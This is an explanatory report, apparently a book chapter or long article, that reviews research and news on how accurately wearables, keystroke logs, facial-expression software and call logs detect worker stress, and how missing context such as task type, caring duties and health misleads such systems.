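Exertion is especially hard to avoid, because few people sit still for a whole working day. Uendes, Antonides and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, tested whether a model could distinguish exertion from mental stress. The heart recordings came from 127 healthy adults in a laboratory, with an average age of 23. The participants did mental arithmetic at a fixed pace, a reaction-time task and a reasoning test, and spent a minute expecting to have to sing. At other times they sat, stood, walked, washed dishes or vacuumed.

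The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 55 features from each. They trained models on some participants and tested them on 26 others. The better model recognised 80% of the stress windows, but it also labelled about half of the other windows as stress. It was right about 79% of the windows in which people stood, but only 42% of those in which they walked, washed dishes or vacuumed, and it labelled the other 58% as mental stress. The researchers had left out running and stair climbing, which they considered easy to distinguish from stress.

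Uendes and colleagues suggest adding a motion sensor, which most watches already contain. Garmin's watch gives no usable stress score during physical activity, which prevents some false alarms but creates gaps. A nurse who rushes between patients for an hour may have no readings for the worst part of her shift.

Movement explains only part of the problem, though. The researchers also measured how often a model would give a random stress window a higher score than a random window without stress. The better model did so 74% of the time in the main test, compared with 50% for guessing. When they retrained it to distinguish stress only from sitting, the figure rose only to 77%. If the 26 test participants had the same mix of activities as the whole group, the model in the main test must also have mislabelled more than half of the seated windows. Some of those windows followed a stressful task,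 before the body had settled, but leaving out the recovery periods raised the main test's figure only from 74% to 75%.

Different kinds of stress also affected the heart differently. When Uendes and colleagues left the singing task out of the training data, the model could hardly distinguish it from the activities without stress, scoring 56%. A model trained only on the singing task scored 76%, so the participants' hearts did respond to the prospect of singing, but the patterns learned from the other tasks didn't apply to it. A product trained on mental arithmetic might miss a worker's dread of speaking at a meeting.

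### Skin conductance

A skin conductance sensor passes a tiny current between two electrodes. Sweat is salty and conducts electricity, so the reading rises when the sweat glands become active. Only the sympathetic branch controls these glands, so skin conductance is in one respect easier to interpret than heart rate. But people also sweat because of heat, exertion, a fever or a hot flush. An exciting phone call can also have the same effect as a frightening one. Some medicines reduce sweating, so a person who takes them may appear calm.

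The skin conductance signal can also be very weak in office work. *An Empirical Study Comparing Unobtrusive Physiological Sensors for Stress Detection* (Akbar, Mark and colleagues, 2019) compared several sensors on 61 people, mostly students, in a simulated office. The participants wrote essays, answered e-mails and presented their essays over video. About half took a standard stress test in which they named the colour of a word's letters and ignored the word itself, and the others watched a relaxing video. Average skin conductance at the wrist didn't rise significantly above the resting level in any of the tasks, including the presentation.

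The wristband detected no meaningful skin conductance for 18 participants. Its dry electrodes needed some sweat to make contact, and people sitting in an air-conditioned room may produce too little. Typing also disturbed the signal. Skin conductance can drift upwards during a long session, so the last task of the day may look the most stressful just because it came last.

The wristband's heart sensor showed no overall rise either. But a chest strap recorded a faster heart rate during the presentation than at rest in 82% of participants, so the wristband had failed to show a real increase clearly.

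A thermal camera that measured sweat around the nose did best, recording a rise in 96% of participants during the presentation. But it also recorded a small rise in 79% of those who watched the relaxing video. Akbar and colleagues defined stress as a rise above a person's resting level, so by their definition the relaxing video stressed most of the people who watched it. A higher cut-off would avoid this, but a developer would have to know how the participants felt to choose one.

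### Typing and mouse movement

Stress can tense the muscles and distract people, so a stressed worker might hit the keys harder, pause more, correct more mistakes or move the mouse less smoothly. In *Under Pressure*, Hernandez, Paredes and colleagues (2014) used a pressure-sensitive keyboard to test whether 24 people typed harder when stressed. More than 79% of them typed with more force under stressful conditions than under relaxed ones. An ordinary keyboard records when someone presses and releases each key, but not how hard, so workplace software has to rely on timing and corrections.

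In that experiment everyone used the same equipment for set tasks. At work, a person's typing can change because of a different keyboard, a laptop used on a train, cold hands, a sore wrist or writing in a second language. The task probably matters most. Ines, for example, types quickly when she copies policy numbers and slowly when she writes to a family to explain why the company won't pay for their roof. Her long pauses during that letter could mean she is distressed or choosing her words carefully.

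People may also react to a deadline in opposite ways. If one worker types faster and another slows down, their average speed may not change, and a model trained on both could learn to ignore typing speed. A personalised model could learn each worker's pattern. Comparing only similar work on the same keyboard, such as policy numbers typed this week and last week, would also help. The software would then need to know what kind of work the person was doing, which keystroke timing alone doesn't reveal.

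### Facial expression

Facial emotion software finds a face in an image, measures its features and assigns a label such as "angry". Developers train it on labelled pictures. The labels often come from people who looked at the pictures, or from the emotion an actor was told to pose, so the software learns which faces look angry to others, even if the people in the pictures weren't angry.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether emotions can be inferred from facial movements. They argued that we can infer anger from a scowl only if people reliably scowl when they are angry and rarely scowl for other reasons. Both must hold across different people, situations and cultures.

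The review found that people scowl when angry, and smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But how they express an emotion varies greatly between cultures, situations, and even people in the same situation. The same facial movements also accompany different emotions, and a scowl often has nothing to do with emotion.

Both kinds of failure are easy to find at work. A receptionist may smile at a customer who has just insulted her, because smiling is part of her job. A programmer may scowl at a screen for an hour because he is concentrating, or because the sun is in his eyes. Software would label the receptionist happy and the programmer angry, even if it measured every facial movement correctly.

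Other researchers think faces carry more information than this suggests. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to occur in particular situations. About 70% of this pattern was shared across 12 regions of the world, which would be very unlikely if facial movements were arbitrary or just a product of local custom.

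The two findings are compatible because Cowen and colleagues compared expressions with situations, not with what the people in the videos said they felt. An expression can be more common at weddings worldwide and still be a poor guide to whether a particular guest is happy. Barrett and colleagues also accept that expressions carry some information. The dispute is mainly about how much, and the evidence so far gives an employer little reason to trust an emotion label assigned to one worker's face.

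Stress is even harder to infer from a face than anger or happiness, because the debate about reading emotions from faces has mostly concerned a handful of emotions that don't include stress. A stressed person may look angry, frightened, sad or blank. A system that reports stress from a face therefore also has to infer stress from a supposed emotion, and that inference needs its own evidence. Eyelid closure is more directly linked to sleepiness, because it is part of falling asleep.

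### Errors in the device

A wrist device can also measure the heartbeat itself incorrectly. Movement shifts the sensor against the skin, and a loose strap makes this worse. Ghazzal and colleagues consider wrist devices generally acceptable for basic HRV measures at rest, but less reliable during intense activity. Manufacturers also process the signal in different ways, which they keep secret, so two brands of watch may give different readings on the same wrist.

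Timing errors affect HRV more than heart rate. Suppose a watch detects one of the beats in the earlier example 60 milliseconds late. The interval before that beat becomes too long and the next one too short, so the five intervals might be 800, 820, 850, 770 and 810 milliseconds. The average is still 810 and the heart rate is still 74, but the RMSSD rises from 28.7 to 48.2 milliseconds, which makes the wearer look considerably more relaxed. A vendor's evidence that its device measures heart rate accurately therefore does not show that it measures HRV accurately.

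Skin tone may also affect a watch's heart rate readings, because most watches use green light, which melanin absorbs. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) compared a Fitbit with a chest strap on 25 young adults. At rest, the Fitbit was off by about three beats a minute, with no significant difference between skin tones. During hard cycling, the average error was 3.5 beats a minute for people with light skin and 16.5 for those with dark skin.

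That large difference comes from a small study. Everyone in the light-skinned group was a woman, while most people in the dark-skinned group were men. Errors in the dark-skinned group varied so much that a few very bad readings may account for much of that group's average error.

Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, found much smaller errors. They tested four brands of watch on 58 people during moderate and vigorous cycling, and the average error ranged from 2.5 to 3.9 beats a minute. Errors were larger for people with the darkest skin, at about 4.5% of their heart rate compared with just under 3% for the others, but only four people were in that group. Unlike in Hung's study, errors did not generally grow with effort.

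Earlier studies also disagreed. Of the ten in a review cited by Hung and colleagues, four found lower accuracy for darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, point out that none of the earlier studies had measured participants' skin melanin. According to *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a review of smartwatch accuracy, researchers have hardly examined whether errors in HRV differ by skin colour.

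Skin tone probably makes little difference to a watch's heart rate readings for someone at a desk, but it is more likely to matter in physical jobs. If a hospital gave watches to its porters, the readings could be least accurate for those with dark skin, and an employer who saw only the resulting stress scores could not tell.

### Why arousal doesn't prove stress

Stress raises arousal, and many stress scores rely on the reverse inference, that an aroused person is stressed. Even with a perfect device, this inference is faulty because other things raise arousal too.

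Arousal can be good evidence of stress where its other causes are rare. The strength of that evidence depends on how common stress and those other causes are. In a laboratory, researchers can limit the other causes by asking people to sit still and keeping the room cool, and they can induce stress with an unpleasant task. A stress detector can therefore work well in a laboratory and fail on an ordinary workday, even if the device measures the pulse equally well in both.

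*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) tested Garmin's stress score in a laboratory. In the main study, 60 people wore a Garmin watch and a chest strap while they rested and did mentally stressful tasks. The score differed significantly between rest and stress, and it correlated with heart rate and RMSSD from the chest strap. But it only marginally predicted how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate was more strongly associated with their answers.

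In daily life, the same score seems to respond at least as much to pleasant feelings as to unpleasant ones. *Are you stressed or just excited?*, a preprint, followed 95 healthy students in the Netherlands for 28 days and asked about their emotions five times a day. Garmin's score was associated with positive emotions of high and moderate intensity, but not with negative ones. It was lower when students felt calmer or more relaxed, and tended to be higher when they felt more enthusiastic.

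The score could still be linked to fear or anger. Healthy students may seldom feel strong negative emotions, which would make a link hard to detect. But an employer who treated high scores as a warning might well check on people who were enjoying themselves, as Ines was during her presentation.

### Stress, tiredness and sleep compared

Siepe and colleagues, who found that a Garmin watch hardly tracked students' stress, also show how much the result depends on which state is measured. They analysed stress, tiredness and sleep separately, using those of the 781 students who had enough data for each.

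| Student's rating, from 1 to 7 | Watch's measure | Students | Change in the watch's measure for each extra point | The same relationship in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 730 | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| "I feel tired right now" | Body battery, 0 to 100 | 781 | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| "Last night, I slept well" | Hours of sleep | 709 | About 20 minutes longer | 0.26 |

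The figure for sleep is ten times the figure for stress, but it doesn't show that the watch measured sleep accurately. The students rated how well they had slept, while the watch estimated how long, and a person can sleep badly for nine hours. Siepe and colleagues also cite a review suggesting that Garmin watches may overestimate sleep time compared with laboratory recordings.

Some public accounts of these results are misleading. Android Authority wrote that watches recorded about two extra hours of sleep on good nights. At 20 minutes per point, two hours is the expected difference between the lowest and highest of the seven ratings, and an ordinary good night would differ from an ordinary bad one by much less. The University of Marburg wrote in its summary of the paper by Siepe and colleagues that the watches accurately detected how well a person had slept, but a relationship of 0.26 is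 too weak to support that claim. According to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, the owners rarely felt stressed when their watches reported stress. But the paper's main result is about whether the two measures rose and fell together, not how often a "stressed" reading was wrong.

Siepe and colleagues tried several ways to find a closer match between the watch's readings and reported stress. People might report their worst moment rather than their average, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the watch's highest readings around each survey. Across the time periods they tried, the average change per point rose only from 0.46 to 0.59. Age, gender and symptoms of depression made no significant difference.

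The link between reported stress and the watch's score was weaker in the two groups that took part in summer, and zero in one of them. Temperature is one possible cause, but the researchers could only speculate. A company that tests a stress score in winter should probably test it again in summer.

Garmin's way of calculating the score may be part of the problem, but the company has not disclosed enough about the algorithm for anyone to reproduce it. About 57% of the scores in the study were between 0 and 25, the range that Garmin describes as rest, and the distribution had an unnatural break at 25. Siepe and colleagues suspect that Garmin may have designed the score this way to avoid telling users too often that they are stressed, which could make it less accurate.

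They also mention a study that used the same model of watch on people who had just been vaccinated. The watches recorded higher heart rates and stress scores for some time afterwards, even in people who reported no side effects. The immune response was real and might be useful for a doctor to know about, but it wasn't what most people mean by stress.

Students differ from workers in ways that could affect all these results. Older workers are more likely to take heart medication, and many workers do physical work or night shifts, which adds other causes of arousal. But some jobs produce stronger and longer stress than student life does, and a watch might detect that more easily. Student results alone therefore can't establish how well a score would work in a particular workplace.

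### A good measure with the wrong name

Makers of these scores can fairly reply that their devices measure something real. The laboratory results suggest that Garmin's score may be a reasonable measure of arousal, and that its main problem is its name. *Are you stressed or just excited?* calls the term "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading to consumers. Siepe and colleagues emphasize that their results don't make the score useless, since it may contain information that people's own reports lack.

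A more accurate name would change what customers expect. Few employers would pay for a dashboard showing which employees' hearts had beaten faster than usual on Monday, or know what to do with it. Unlike her manager, the wearer usually knows whether she had just run for a bus, argued with a customer or heard that her daughter had passed an exam, so she can make better use of the reading.

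## Task type, caring duties and other circumstances the sensors miss

A manager who sees only a worker's stress score has to guess what caused it. Even if the sensors measured everything correctly, the guess may be wrong because the cause isn't in the data. For example, a system may attribute a worker's short sleep to her workload when she was up all night with a sick child. The guess may also be wrong because the same behaviour means different things in different jobs and lives. An hour without typing is unusual for a data-entry clerk but normal for a therapist seeing a client.

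An employer knows who its therapists are, so it could at least set a different rule for them. It doesn't know that a worker has a sick child, and could find out only by asking her or by monitoring her life at home.

### Work that leaves no keystrokes

People who read printouts, think, make phone calls or look after someone face to face can work for hours without touching a keyboard. In the New York Times investigation *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, Kantor and Sundaram (2022) described what happened when employers counted such work as idle time. They found that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked individual workers' productivity.

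At UnitedHealth, Jessica Hornig supervised two dozen social workers and therapists who saw patients with drug addiction and other serious problems. She said their laptops marked them as idle soon after they stopped typing, even if they were in a sensitive conversation with a patient. The company rated them from 1 to 5 on how long they had been digitally active, and the rating affected their pay. Her team spent hours each week putting together other records of their work. A company spokesman replied that no single measure can fully assess a person's performance and that the company considers several factors.

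Carol Kraemer, a senior finance executive, worked for a group of software companies that paid its remote staff only for time when its software detected activity. Calculations on paper didn't count unless someone approved them as "manual time", and mentoring her staff often left no digital trace. Kraemer said she had to spend 55 to 60 hours at the computer to have 40 hours counted, so the company left out 27% to 33% of her time. The missing time included offline work and the chatting and mulling things over that she found necessary to do her job.

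These are individual workers' accounts, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Former supervisors at Kraemer's employer also told Kantor and Sundaram that the software had exposed people who played video games or ran programs that imitated typing. A long idle period can therefore be evidence that someone isn't working, but a keyboard log alone can't show whether they were avoiding work or in a counselling session.

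The employers in these cases wanted to measure productivity, but a wellbeing score based on the same logs would contain the same error. Suppose a social worker works eight hours a day and spends three of them with patients. Her laptop can record at most five productive hours, so ActivTrak's default rule with a seven-hour goal would class her as underutilized. Her employer could correct this by lowering her goal to five hours, which would lower the cut-off to four. But in a week of emergencies she might spend five hours a day with patients, and the laptop would record only three. The rule would then class her as underutilized again, and the logs would make the most draining week of her year look like a light one.

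Recording offline work by hand helps only if the record includes what made the work hard. Kantor and Sundaram also reported on hospice chaplains in Minnesota, whose employer, Allina Health, used a points system instead of a sensor. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, a funeral earned one and three-quarters, and a phone call to grieving relatives earned a quarter. One chaplain, Heather Thonvold, admitted that she sometimes earned points by looking in on a sleeping patient and talking to the nurse. Anyone who used the points to estimate the chaplains' emotional strain would have counted that visit the same as an hour with a frightened patient. Allina said that the system had balanced workloads better and that patient satisfaction and staff engagement scores had risen.

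In December 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 for software that treated 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse input as inactivity, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The company could deduct pay unless employees justified the time or made it up (Arthur Cox, 2025). The CNIL fined the company partly for excessive surveillance, but it also found that the software didn't count working hours reliably.

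Employers can reduce such errors by allowing longer pauses. HRreview's *Amazon fined millions for ‘excessive’ worker surveillance* reports that the CNIL fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million and warned that close monitoring could force workers to justify even brief interruptions of scanning. In response, Amazon extended the time limit for its inactivity indicator from 10 to 30 minutes, according to BCLP's *Employee Monitoring* (2024). The new limit avoids flagging a warehouse worker who talks to a colleague for 15 minutes. It would still flag a social worker in a 50-minute session, and a one-hour limit would miss most of the idleness that employers want to find. Knowing that the social worker had an appointment would help more than any change to the limit.

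### Stress during and between phone calls

Call centres keep better records of conversations than most workplaces, because their software logs the start and length of every call. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers*, used these logs to study stress at a city government's call centre in South Korea. After every call for a month, 18 agents rated how stressed they had been on a scale of 1 to 5. A Fitbit recorded their heart rate and steps, a tablet next to the keyboard recorded the desk's movements, and another sensor measured carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity.

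Lee and colleagues excluded three agents whose ratings they considered unreliable, two of whom had almost always reported low stress. This left 7,442 calls from 15 agents. The researchers counted a call as stressful if the agent rated it above his or her own average, and about 32% of calls were stressful by this definition.

They then tested how much time before each rating a model should consider. With data from the last five minutes, their best model scored a stressful call above another call 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With data from the last 30 minutes, the figure was about 60%. The average call lasted less than five minutes, so a half-hour average could mix an abusive call with several routine requests for bus times. A model that used the start and end of each call did about as well as the five-minute one.

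Eight of the 13 agents interviewed said that the outcome of one call could affect the next, and four said they sometimes had too little time to recover between calls. If software used the pauses between calls as a resting baseline, it could include leftover stress in the baseline and then underestimate the stress of the next call.

Agents also reacted to stress in opposite ways. Seven said they moved less during a stressful call, and some of them described giving up because they felt powerless. Five reported more active responses, such as sighing, drinking water or making forceful gestures under the desk. Little movement could therefore mean that an agent was calm or that they had given up. One agent said that getting up usually meant being very stressed, sometimes too stressed to log the finished call first, but a wellness app that rewards steps would count that walk as a healthy break.

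Even a perfect call log doesn't record the feelings agents hide. One agent described listening to a caller vent for about 11 minutes, pretending to be happy when the caller felt better, and being hurt behind the smile. A model might have flagged that call because of its length. But Lee and colleagues point out that the strain of suppressing feelings may not rise steadily with call length, and a one-minute insult may hurt just as much.

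### Caring duties and split days

People who look after children or relatives may split their workday into several parts, and common measures can then be misleading even if their total hours are ordinary. Suppose Ines works from 8:30 to 16:00 with half an hour for lunch, fetches her son, and works again from 20:45 to 21:45. A colleague without caring duties works from 8:30 to 17:00 with the same lunch break. Both work eight hours a day, five days a week.

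| Measure | Ines | Colleague | What a system might conclude about Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time per day | 8 hours | 8 hours | Normal workload |
| Work after 18:00 per week | 5 hours | None | Overwork |
| Time from first to last activity | 13 hours 15 minutes | 8 hours 30 minutes | Overwork |
| Activity between 16:00 and 17:00 | None | 1 hour | Disengagement |
| Time from last activity to the next morning's start | 10 hours 45 minutes | 15 hours 30 minutes | Poor recovery |

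Microsoft's figure for employees who work more than three hours a week outside normal hours would include Ines but not her colleague. She would lose the arrangement that lets her collect her son if the employer responded by blocking e-mail after 18:00, or if it required everyone to be available until 17:00.

But Ines's total hours don't show that she is fine. She may be tired of starting work again just when she could sit down, and she has less uninterrupted time to rest than her colleague. Late e-mail helped predict burnout scores in the study that Rana and colleagues cite. To test whether it also does so for carers, researchers would have to record who had caring duties and compare people with similar total hours. They would also need to ask whether workers chose to split the day, since a parent who wants to leave early is in a different position from one whose manager schedules calls at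 21:00.

Sleep data raises a similar problem. Suppose a man looks after his mother, who has dementia and wakes him at 02:00 and 04:00. His watch correctly records short, broken sleep, but not the cause. A stress programme might advise him to go to bed earlier or drink less coffee. His manager might give some of his work to others, which could help or take away the part of the day he enjoys most.

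If a worker has cared for his mother at home for three years, software that compares him with his own average might report that he is sleeping normally, because that average already includes the nights she disrupts. If she then spent two weeks in a care home, his scores would improve, and an employer that had just started a wellness course might attribute the improvement to the course.

Whether the cause of a worker's fatigue matters depends on what the employer wants to know. Someone who is about to drive a bus after three hours of sleep is dangerous whether he was up working to a deadline or caring for a parent. But to find out whether his job is harming him, the employer has to separate the effects of the job from those of his life at home.

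### Health, disability and time zones

Health can change both how people feel and what sensors record. Five call agents interviewed by Lee and colleagues said that conditions such as poor sleep or a sore throat affected their stress, and four women said they were more sensitive during their periods. The researchers had asked about health and sleep every morning, but had not specifically recorded menstrual cycles or sore throats. An agent might therefore report high stress after a call that would normally be only a minor nuisance, and nothing in the call log would explain the rating.

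A disability can make ordinary activity measures misleading. If an employer compares employees with their team's average, one who dictates her reports may appear idle because she types almost nothing, and one with a tremor may appear agitated because he moves the mouse constantly. Comparing each employee with their own past data would avoid this error, unless the disability varies from day to day, as chronic pain often does.

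Time zones are much easier to handle, because software needs only an employee's location to apply the right working hours. But a global team may still hold its meetings at 17:00 London time, which in winter is 9:00 in Vancouver and 22:30 in Mumbai, so only the employee in Mumbai gives up an evening for a meeting that is equally long for everyone.

### What people expect to go wrong

*Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* is based on interviews in 2022 with 33 people about how systems that infer wellbeing might affect them at work. They came from 12 organisations in the United States, Canada, Britain and India. Eleven worked in roles such as management, human resources and law, where they could influence whether an organisation adopted such technology. Another eleven helped design or build AI, and the remaining eleven were workers whom such a system might monitor.

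Each participant looked at four storyboards, which are short comic strips of a hypothetical system in use. The storyboards covered working hours and schedules; e-mail notifications and focused work; emotions and social interactions; and productivity and suitability for a job. In each one, a worker had a problem, a system collected data and intervened, and things turned out well. The researchers left out details such as the system's accuracy so that participants could question them. If a participant couldn't think of any concerns, the interviewer showed them a list of possible harms.

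Several people worried that managers would overlook circumstances that explained the data. A worker in compliance management pointed out that someone might not be engaging with a task because of a personality conflict, events in their life or a different time zone. A marketing consultant worried that a manager would give a bigger bonus to someone who worked longer hours, without checking whether that person was chatting with friends on Facebook. Missing context could make a worker look worse, as in the first example, or better, as in the second.

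An AI ethics director feared that even data about groups could mislead. If women felt unproductive during their periods, an analyst might conclude that women in general were less productive or less passionate about their jobs. Microsoft shows managers only group figures, which protects Ines's privacy but wouldn't prevent this mistake, because averaging evens out random differences between people but not a circumstance that many women share.

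The marketing consultant also objected to standard advice. In one storyboard, a system offered energising tips to a tired worker. The consultant said their own tiredness might come from illness, boredom with the work, or "a small baby that's teething", and that such tips were unlikely to address the cause. The consultant might need sick leave for an illness, different work to relieve boredom, or flexible hours to care for a baby.

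An AI researcher said a system might tell someone to go home after a long day when she was staying late to avoid an unhappy home, which could make her situation worse. Another pointed out that a suggestion to take a break could help someone who wanted a sustainable routine but harm someone who was trying to get promoted. A sales worker feared that a manager would see their full schedule and refuse to give them an exciting new project. In each example, accurate data about hours could still lead to a wrong conclusion about what the worker wanted.

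Some people also thought that a wrong conclusion could itself do harm. An AI engineer said it would be like being gaslit to do well at a job and then hear from a system that the number of completed tasks suggested a struggle. Many preferred a system that connected workers with a person who could help over one that gave advice itself.

The workers also saw benefits. A system can detect that somebody is working far too much even if it misses a lot of context. One worker, from a culture where it was shameful to discuss wellbeing with a manager, thought a record of working hours could help start the conversation. Another had once taken on so many projects that they worked through typhoid, and believed such a system might have prevented this.

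These harms and benefits are participants' predictions, since nobody in the study used a working system. All the participants were information workers, 29 of them at organisations with more than 10,000 employees. The list of possible harms may have suggested some of their worries, while the researchers suspected that some people were too optimistic because they thought they were testing a product. The interviews are most useful as a source of cases for a validation study. For instance, a developer could recruit parents of babies and people with boring jobs, and check whether the system's advice helped either group.

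### Facial expressions with and without context

If missing context causes errors, adding it should reduce them. *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 15 employees of a large technology company. For one day, a program used video from a webcam on each person's monitor to estimate the probabilities of eight expressions, including anger, happiness and a neutral face. It also logged typing, mouse movement, application windows and distance from the screen. The employees were supposed to write in a diary how they felt every 30 minutes and whenever they started a new task.

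The 15 participants made 331 diary entries, of which 215 had matching data from the program. Kaur and colleagues classed both the entries and the expressions as positive, neutral or negative. For 11 of the participants, the program's strongest label was "neutral" all day, presumably because people show little expression while working at a computer. When the researchers ignored the neutral label and used the strongest of the others, it matched the diary in 35.4% of cases, compared with the third expected from picking one of the three classes at random.

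Interviews the next day explained some of the errors. The program had counted one employee's yawns as surprise, which the researchers classed as positive, so an exhausted person's yawns could be recorded as positive emotion. A short employee who sat far from the screen, and so looked up at it, was classified as angry. Another kept glancing at people who walked past the office and suspected that the program had classified the sideways looks as contempt.

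Kaur and colleagues then tried to improve the match. They removed expressions that were present for nearly the whole day, such as the "sad" look the program detected in all of the women, and looked for moments when another expression was stronger than usual for that person. This raised the match only from 35.4% to 36.3%, or from 76 to 78 of the 215 cases.

Adding context made a much bigger difference. Employees had explained that they often looked negative when absorbed in a task, even though they felt good about it. The researchers therefore changed negative and neutral labels to positive whenever someone was typing or using the mouse a lot and leaning towards the screen. The match rose to 58.6%, or 126 cases.

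This is an improvement, but the figure probably overstates how well the rule would work elsewhere. Kaur and colleagues developed it from interviews with the same 15 people whose diaries they used to test it. The rule also assumes that busy people are content, so a worker angrily answering a complaint would count as positive. With the rule, the program labelled 28 neutral diary entries as positive, up from 11. When the researchers applied the rule to the strongest expressions without first removing the usual ones, the match fell from 35.4% to 30.2%.

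The employees were more impressed, and judged 85% of the 215 cases accurate when they saw charts of the program's output alongside their activity and diary entries. But they were judging how well it had described their facial movements and activity, which are easier to get right than feelings. Many had also expected it to do badly. A buyer who sees a convincing demonstration should therefore ask whether the users wrote down their feelings before or after they saw the result.

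### Activity, sleep and call logs as context

Stojchevska, Steenwinckel and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the added value of context during stress detection from wearable data*, tested simpler kinds of context on many more people. They used data from a study of about 1,000 office workers who spent five days wearing a wristband that recorded movement, skin temperature and skin conductance. An app asked them every hour how stressed they were and whether they had been sitting, walking, cycling or doing something similar. Each morning it asked when they had slept.

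The researchers trained models to classify each hour as no, medium or high stress. They first used the workers' own reports of activity and sleep as context. They then repeated the test on a smaller group whose activity and sleep they could also infer from the wristband, so that workers would not have to report either. The table shows how often each model was right, with a simple comparison in the last row.

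| Data used by the model | Workers' own reports, 827 people | Workers' own reports, smaller group of 380 | Inferred context, same 380 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body signals only | 40.6% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Body signals and activity | 43.1% | 38.8% | 43.4% |
| Body signals and sleep | 42.5% | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| Body signals, activity and sleep | 45.5% | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| Always answering "no stress" | 52.2% | 51.8% | 51.8% |

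In the larger group, adding both kinds of context raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Stojchevska and colleagues attribute this mainly to fewer false alarms, which makes sense because knowing that someone was cycling helps distinguish sweat caused by exercise from sweat caused by stress. But always predicting "no stress" would have been more accurate than any of the models.

That comparison is a little unfair, because such a program would never find anyone who was stressed. The researchers had given the rarer stress levels more weight in training, which can lower accuracy but helps a model detect them. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Multiplied by 100, it is 0 for chance-level agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. Context raised it from 7.8 to 11.2 in the larger group, so even with context the models did only slightly better than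 chance.

The results for inferred context are less consistent. Adding the inferred activity raised accuracy from 40.2% to 43.4% but lowered kappa from 2.1 to 1.1, so the extra correct answers may have come from guessing "no stress" more often. The smaller test used only 618 stress reports. Stojchevska and colleagues conclude that developers can rely on the wristband alone, without workers' own reports of context, but these figures only weakly support that.

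The researchers also tested only the context that is easiest to collect. Knowing that a man was sitting doesn't show whether he was reading a novel on the train or listening to his boss criticise him, and his sleep times don't show that his baby woke him. Better information about tasks might help more, and the call-centre study gives some support for this. When Lee and colleagues took the call logs out of a model that used every source, it ranked stressful calls above others about four percentage points less often. No other source mattered as much, and adding workers' own reports of things like sleep, health and snacks made almost no difference.

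Personalised models, which learn from an individual's own data, can also account for how that person reacts to stress, such as whether an agent goes still or fidgets. In the call-centre study, models that used an agent's own earlier calls typically began to outperform the general model once they had about 330 calls. An agent handling the average number of calls per day in the data would have to rate every call for roughly 14 working days to provide that many. Even then, predictions for five of the 15 agents were no better on either of the two main measures. A personalised model would also have no information about a temporary condition such as a sore throat.

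### The cost in privacy

Workers may not want their employer to know much of the missing context. A system that considered menstrual periods, a mother's dementia and an unhappy marriage might interpret stress scores more accurately. It would also give the employer an intimate record of each worker's life, which a manager could use when deciding whom to promote or dismiss.

Attempts to collect context can go too far. The French real estate company's software took screenshots every 3 to 15 minutes, which could help to distinguish someone reading a contract from someone who has gone for a walk. But as Lewis Silkin notes, the screenshots could also include sensitive personal information, and the CNIL found that the company had no legal basis for taking them.

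Some information that might explain a sensor reading involves people who never agreed to take part, and protecting their privacy can mean giving it up. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, four of the 15 employees worked in shared or open offices, and the researchers had to discard data about other people's faces. Lee and colleagues left out the audio of calls because many callers hadn't consented and few recordings were available. The agents in that study said noise also affected their stress, but the company's rules prohibited noise sensors.

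Monitoring can also change the behaviour it records. A participant in *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* expected workers to become more self-conscious if they knew someone was analysing their messages. Kantor and Sundaram report that Kraemer sometimes did mindless busywork to accumulate clicks, and that managers at UnitedHealth reminded some staff to jiggle the mouse during meetings. If workers respond this way, collecting more data can produce a less accurate picture of their day.

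Lee and colleagues recommend starting with the least intrusive data, such as call logs, and adding sensors only if they allow a new kind of support. Developers can also limit what leaves the worker's computer. The program that Kaur and colleagues used analysed video there and never stored it. Even so, one employee said they wouldn't install it unless nobody else could access the data.

Asking workers what happened may be less intrusive than tracking them. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, considered an employer that wanted to use webcam images to check whether remote workers were at work. It thought this was probably unlawful and suggested that the employer check login times instead and let workers explain any discrepancies, according to Lewis Silkin. Under a similar arrangement, Ines could explain her visit to the flooded kitchen without anyone tracking her location.

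How much a worker needs to reveal depends on what her employer is trying to infer. She can stop software from treating an hour as idle by marking it "away from computer" in her calendar, without revealing whether she was with a client or a doctor. The employer would need to know more to interpret her stress score for that hour, and she may reasonably prefer that it not calculate one.

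## Testing accuracy: from laboratory scores to real workplaces

Published accuracy scores for stress detection are often high, and often ranged from 75% to 95% in the studies that Rana and colleagues reviewed. But when researchers compare sensor signals with what workers report in ordinary life, they tend to find weak correlations. Both results can come from the same data.

*Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers*, a 2022 Microsoft Research study by Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues, followed 46 remote workers for a month. The researchers recorded keyboard and mouse use, faces, calendars and e-mail, and asked about stress roughly every hour. Their best model distinguished high stress from low with an F1 score of 78%. But none of the passive signals they found to be related to stress at that moment had a correlation with it stronger than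 0.10.

An F1 score combines precision, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so the score is high only if both are high.

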